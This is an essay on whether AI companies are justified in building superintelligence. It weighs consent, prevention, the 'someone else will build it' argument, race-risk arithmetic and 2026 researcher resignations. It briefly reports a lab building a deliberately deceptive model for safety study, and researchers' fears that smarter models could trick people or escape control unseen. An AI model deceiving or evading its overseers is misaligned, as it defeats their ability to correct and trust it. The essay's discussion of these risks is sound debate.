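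Much depends on what the shaping involves. Keeping superintelligence from killing people, or from giving one group permanent control over everyone else, doesn't require permission, just as a passer-by doesn't need the owner's permission to put out a house fire. People who agree about little else can agree on these aims. But the right to prevent such harms doesn't include a right to decide which values a superintelligence should promote, who should receive the wealth, or whether humans should merge with machines. Those decisions need the consent of the people who will live with the result.

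The comparison fails on the question of how much risk to take. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old might refuse 1%. No expert can make that choice for them, but a company that trains a dangerous system makes it for everyone, including people who have never heard of the company.

Democratic government solves only part of this problem. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, whose government has the most power over the leading companies. Roughly four people in five live in neither the United States nor China. Future people, who may have the most to lose, can't vote anywhere. A worldwide vote isn't realistic within a few years, so the best substitute is probably to avoid decisions that later voters and other countries couldn't reverse. Entrenchment is a worry even when the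 people in charge mean well, because an elected government that used superintelligence to fix its own values permanently would deprive its successors of a choice, as an authoritarian one would.

Dafoe describes a related complaint, that calling human-level AI inevitable deprives citizens of the power to imagine it differently. He answers that a naive view of what they can change does people no good, and that they should put their effort where it will last. Both points seem right, but they leave open who judges what can be changed. If the companies make that judgment, they settle much of what citizens should be deciding.

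### Whether prevention comes first

The duty to shape superintelligence assumes that it is coming. If people could prevent it, they would first have to ask whether they should.

Borretti thinks they should, because he doubts that any way of building it can go well. His example is mass unemployment. If AI did every job better than people, governments could tax the machines and pay everyone an income. But a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have little reason to educate them or even keep them alive, and people watched by superintelligent machines could not rebel. Borretti calls this a problem with no solution and dismisses talk of laws and institutions as shuffling papers. In terms of the product, he thinks *d* is zero, so only *p* is worth changing.

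He may be too pessimistic. Governments already support pensioners who will never work again, partly because they vote and partly because other people love them. He could answer that these protections rest on workers the state needs. Nobody has seen a society without such workers, so neither side can be confident. But anyone who gives his argument even moderate weight has a strong reason to consider prevention before refining plans for a good outcome.

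Anyone who hopes superintelligence would be wonderful has to weigh that benefit against the danger. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good, building it is a bad bet once the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two are equally large, the limit is 50%. This calculation favours building because it treats the choice as now or never. People who decline today can usually build it later, but they can't undo a catastrophe.

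A delay could also lose lives, because superintelligence might save some of the roughly 60 million people who die each year, about 0.75% of those now alive. Suppose, very generously, that it would end all death on the day it arrived. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence prevented only some deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough. Someone who expects humanity to last a billion years would accept a year's delay for a reduction of about one in a billion, provided that waiting brought no great dangers of its own.

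On these figures, people who care only about those now alive should favour waiting while researchers are making quick progress on safety, and stop waiting once another year would add little safety. They would want a permanent ban only if they expected the danger to stay high forever. Longtermists should be willing to wait much longer. Neither group has a good reason to hurry while the danger is several percent and falling.

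Prevention might fail, so people who favour it still have reason to do some shaping, just as a captain steering away from an iceberg should also check the lifeboats. But work on one aim can defeat the other, and this happens more easily with AI than with ships. A company that stays at the front of the field to make AI safer also advances AI capabilities, which makes prevention harder.

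## Whether "someone else will build it" justifies building it

A duty to shape superintelligence does not imply a duty to build it, since people can also shape it by drafting safety laws or, like METR's evaluators, by looking for dangerous behaviour. To justify building it as a way of shaping it, a company has to show that taking part gives it influence it couldn't have from outside, and that this influence does more good than its participation does harm. The usual defence of both claims is that somebody else would build it anyway.

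Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He does not believe that its medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. In his view, "the only viable justifications" appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it instead. He adds that people can use this reasoning badly, for example when they mostly want to be part of the action.

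### The companies' reasoning

Anthropic gives its own reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses to train its models. The company acknowledges that it is developing what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet on our part". It is betting that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the document, according to the credits in the online edition, *Claude's constitution*.

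Because of the word "if," someone who thinks governments could still stop powerful AI gets no reason from this sentence to build it. The sentence also concerns powerful AI in general, so the bet could be good for models like today's but bad for superintelligence.

Anthropic has also given reasons that depend less on rivals. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, Vox's July 2023 profile of the company, reported its leaders' view that safety research requires advanced models. One team was deliberately making a deceptive version of Claude to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. The needs of safety research are a good reason to have access to a capable model, but a weaker reason to build the most capable one. Amodei also defends what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety advances spread to its competitors.

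Other companies started with similar fears. Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox* says that OpenAI exists to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. The claim about xAI is doubtful, since Elon Musk started it after falling out with OpenAI. But the pattern is real, and OpenAI's leaders used a version of the same argument in 2023 when they called superintelligence difficult to stop. All these founders could be right only if each new company were more careful than the one it feared, and few outsiders would say that care has risen steadily from DeepMind to xAI.

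### George and the keener chemist

Philosophers debated this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who would speed up the research.

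If only results matter, George should take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams doubted this, and he objected to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he lives by, and judging only by results would require him to drop it whenever someone else's plans made that useful.

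A researcher with a job offer from an AI company may be in almost exactly George's position. If the researcher thinks the work is wrong, Williams gives them a reason to refuse even if a worse person takes the post, but he gives no such reason to someone who thinks careful development is worthwhile. The founders of a new company are in a different position from George, whose laboratory already existed. Anthropic's founders can say that OpenAI would have carried on without them, but not that Anthropic would have existed anyway, since nobody else was going to start it.

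George would also do good only by working less zealously than his employer pays him to. A safety researcher can do good by doing the job well, so it is easier for them to accept the offer honestly.

Jonathan Glover had more sympathy for judging acts by their results. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he took seriously the possibility that refusing only keeps a person's hands clean while the harm goes ahead. But he thought people who say their choice makes no difference often overlook side effects, such as making it easier for others to choose the same. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, makes this complaint about Anthropic. In a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), he said that if a company so worried about safety is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

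Glover also argued against the idea that a tiny contribution doesn't count. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one whole bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

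The same calculation can make an employee's share look large. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff raises the chance that everyone dies by three percentage points. That is 240 million expected deaths among people now alive, or 48,000 per employee. If the company instead lowers the chance by two points, it saves 32,000 expected lives per employee. So an employee can't dismiss the question by saying that one person hardly matters.

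### Harms that several people cause together

Crediting each person with an equal share of a group's result can mislead when somebody else would step in, as Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place. The miners will live either way, so you should go and save the ten, even though your equal share of the first rescue would be 25 lives.

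Replaceability weakens the case for staying at an AI company as well as the case for leaving. Suppose a safety researcher's replacement would do 80% as much good. By staying, the researcher adds only the other 20%. Outside work that nobody else would do is better if it does more than 20% as much good as the company job. The case for staying is stronger when good replacements are scarce or the company would leave the post empty.

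Parfit did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse for harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter changed whether he died. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. So even if OpenAI and Anthropic can each truthfully say that the other would build superintelligence anyway, that doesn't show that they are doing nothing wrong together.

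Carlsmith replies that such an argument might direct Anthropic to act on the policy it wants every company to follow, but that some rivals have made statements suggesting they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. He therefore doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, made a related point to Wiblin in 2025 when he rejected the view that all the companies wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. His claim was easier to believe before the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Musk in backing Amodei's call for a slowdown. If they meant it, Anthropic has more reason to seek an agreement with them than to try to beat them.

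The shooting case also differs from AI in a way that helps Anthropic, because the second gunman doesn't make the death any less likely, whereas a careful AI company claims to reduce the danger. Parfit's principle is a strong objection to a company that only matches its rivals. Whether it also condemns a company that claims to lower the total risk depends on whether that claim is true.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally play a part in it, regardless of how much difference they make. Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs affected the outcome much, although every crew took part in destroying the city.

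By this standard, Anthropic can't disown its part in the race by pointing to OpenAI. A researcher who trains its models is plainly taking part, and so is a safety researcher whose work helps the company release them, even if they would rather nobody built them. An outside evaluator who can publish a damning report is not taking part in the same way. Kutz's view suggests that participants who stay owe an honest account to the people they put at risk. It doesn't require anyone to resign, since people can have good reasons to take part in something and still have to answer for it.

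### When a careful company makes things worse

Suppose a careless company will build superintelligence with a 20% risk of disaster, and a careful one could build it with a 15% risk. If the careful company joins the race, it has a 40% chance of being first. The risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 20%, or 18%, so joining lowers it by two percentage points. But if its entry also speeds up the race and adds three points of risk, the total is 21% and the company should stay out. With that extra risk, it would need more than a 60% chance of being first for joining to lower the total.

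The answer changes again with what else is true.

| What happens | Risk if the careful company stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of coming first changes | 20% | 18% |
| Its entry also adds 3 points of risk | 20% | 21% |
| Its entry adds 3 points, but the careless company copies its methods and cuts its own risk to 16% | 20% | 18.6% |
| Governments would have had a 10% chance of stopping the careless company, and entry removes that chance | 18% | 18% |
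| The careless company still builds if it comes second, with a 10% risk | 20% | 21.4% |

These figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. Copying is valuable because it helps in the 60% of cases where the careful company loses. In the third row, entry would break even if the careless company cut its own risk by only about 1.7 points, which is the best argument for a "race to the top".

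The fourth row shows how much the assumption that superintelligence is "coming regardless" matters. If there is even a 10% chance of preventing it, and joining would eliminate that chance, the loss would cancel the whole benefit of joining. A company that used its position to argue for regulation might raise the chance instead.

The last row assumes that the danger continues after the first superintelligence exists. If the careless company's later system carries more than about a 6% risk, the careful company gains nothing by coming first, even if its entry doesn't speed anything up. A careful winner would need some way to make later systems safe or to stop them. In *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a Mint columnist asks why an intelligence explosion that started at Anthropic would make everyone safer, and complains that Amodei hasn't explained this. The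 column also quotes Anthropic's argument from June 2026 that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". That is a reason to keep the lead, but it doesn't explain what the leader would do with it.

Companies also have to estimate how careful they are, and they are poor judges of this. A founder who believes the company's risk is 15% when it is really 20% gains nothing by coming first and still speeds up the race.

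### The resignations

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned in September 2026 after three years working on the first stage of training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his explanation of why people who fear AI still build it. He said many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

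Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that trying to make superintelligence safe in a hurry should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better way. Under that standard, a company would have to rule out alternatives such as a ban or an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic's bet requires only that taking part is better than leaving the field to others.

His testimony about present wrongdoing is weaker than his language suggests. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what would happen as pressure grew. He had been there only four months, but he left before any of his shares vested, so he had little to gain financially. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safety team in February, did describe present pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher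 quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Coxon's departure was unusual because people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He considered the risk from current models low.

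Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon and was about to join METR when Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his own departure sooner than planned, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He described safety researchers who feel trapped because they believe that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton thinks governments won't find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, and thinks even holding progress to its present pace could be a win.

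In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and said he wasn't judging those who stay. But he argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also admitted that he had once dismissed warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Bengio is not a neutral adviser, since he is recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit AI laboratory. But LawZero does give people who leave a place to work, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

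In November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit first. One researcher, quoted in International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

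OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had said on 18 November that it had paused some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't judge whether these delays were long enough, because the companies keep the details of their unreleased models private.

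The argument continued on 1 December, when Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published an open letter to former colleagues. According to ITHome's Chinese report on the letter, *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh was no longer convinced that Anthropic's existence made the world better. Zarkesh worries that because the company justifies its work by distrusting its rivals, it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh also disputes the "race to the top", arguing that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped would follow. The next day Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow parts of the development of its next models for safety reasons.

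### Whether to stay or leave

The best case for staying is that some useful things can be done only from inside, and that the people who care most about them should be there. Carlsmith's examples are studying frightening behaviour in the newest models, sharing the results, setting good industry practice and supporting the right regulation. If everyone who feared superintelligence resigned, those who feared it least would decide whether to train the next model. People who stay can still speak out, as Hubinger's reply shows. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith arranged that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, and that he would need approval only to write about his work there.

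But Carlsmith is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing good things at great cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

The best case for leaving starts with these companies' dependence on a small number of skilled people. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that public pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. This threat wouldn't work if researchers were easy to replace. People who leave can also speak without approval, give governments expertise they lack, and stop lending the company their reputations. Carlsmith himself accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety community's talent.

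Leaving doesn't always work this way. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the hundredth resignation will get less attention than the first, and a quiet departure may only open a vacancy. Resigning to join METR is also very different from resigning to retire. METR's researchers could study Anthropic from inside only because the company let them in, which was presumably easier because some employees wanted outside scrutiny.

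For these reasons, the right choice probably differs between employees. Someone whose main job is to make models more capable has a weak case for staying, since the good they do depends almost entirely on whether their employer is the right company to win. A safety researcher with real influence over whether a model is trained has a much stronger case. A safety researcher whose warnings have no effect should probably leave and say why.

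It would help settle the dispute to know whether rivals adopt a careful company's safety practices sooner than they otherwise would have. It would also help to know who replaces people who resign, and whether safety work suffers. If the replacements are nearly as good, those who stay are adding less than they think. Outside audits could test the five-point difference in the example by comparing how carefully the companies behave, which the companies can't credibly measure themselves.

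The laws a company supports are also evidence of why it builds. According to Wiblin, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would have to prove an imminent risk in court to get an order halting training, and the order would expire after 45 days. A company that builds only because it can't stop its rivals should want governments to be able to stop everyone. Supporting a weak power to halt training counts against that reason, although a company might also fear that officials would misuse a strong one.

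The clearest evidence would be a condition for stopping that Anthropic published in advance. Amodei has said the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he has not said what would persuade it. If it named the test results that would persuade it, or the date by which it needed a plan for aligning superintelligence, its employees could check whether it kept its word.
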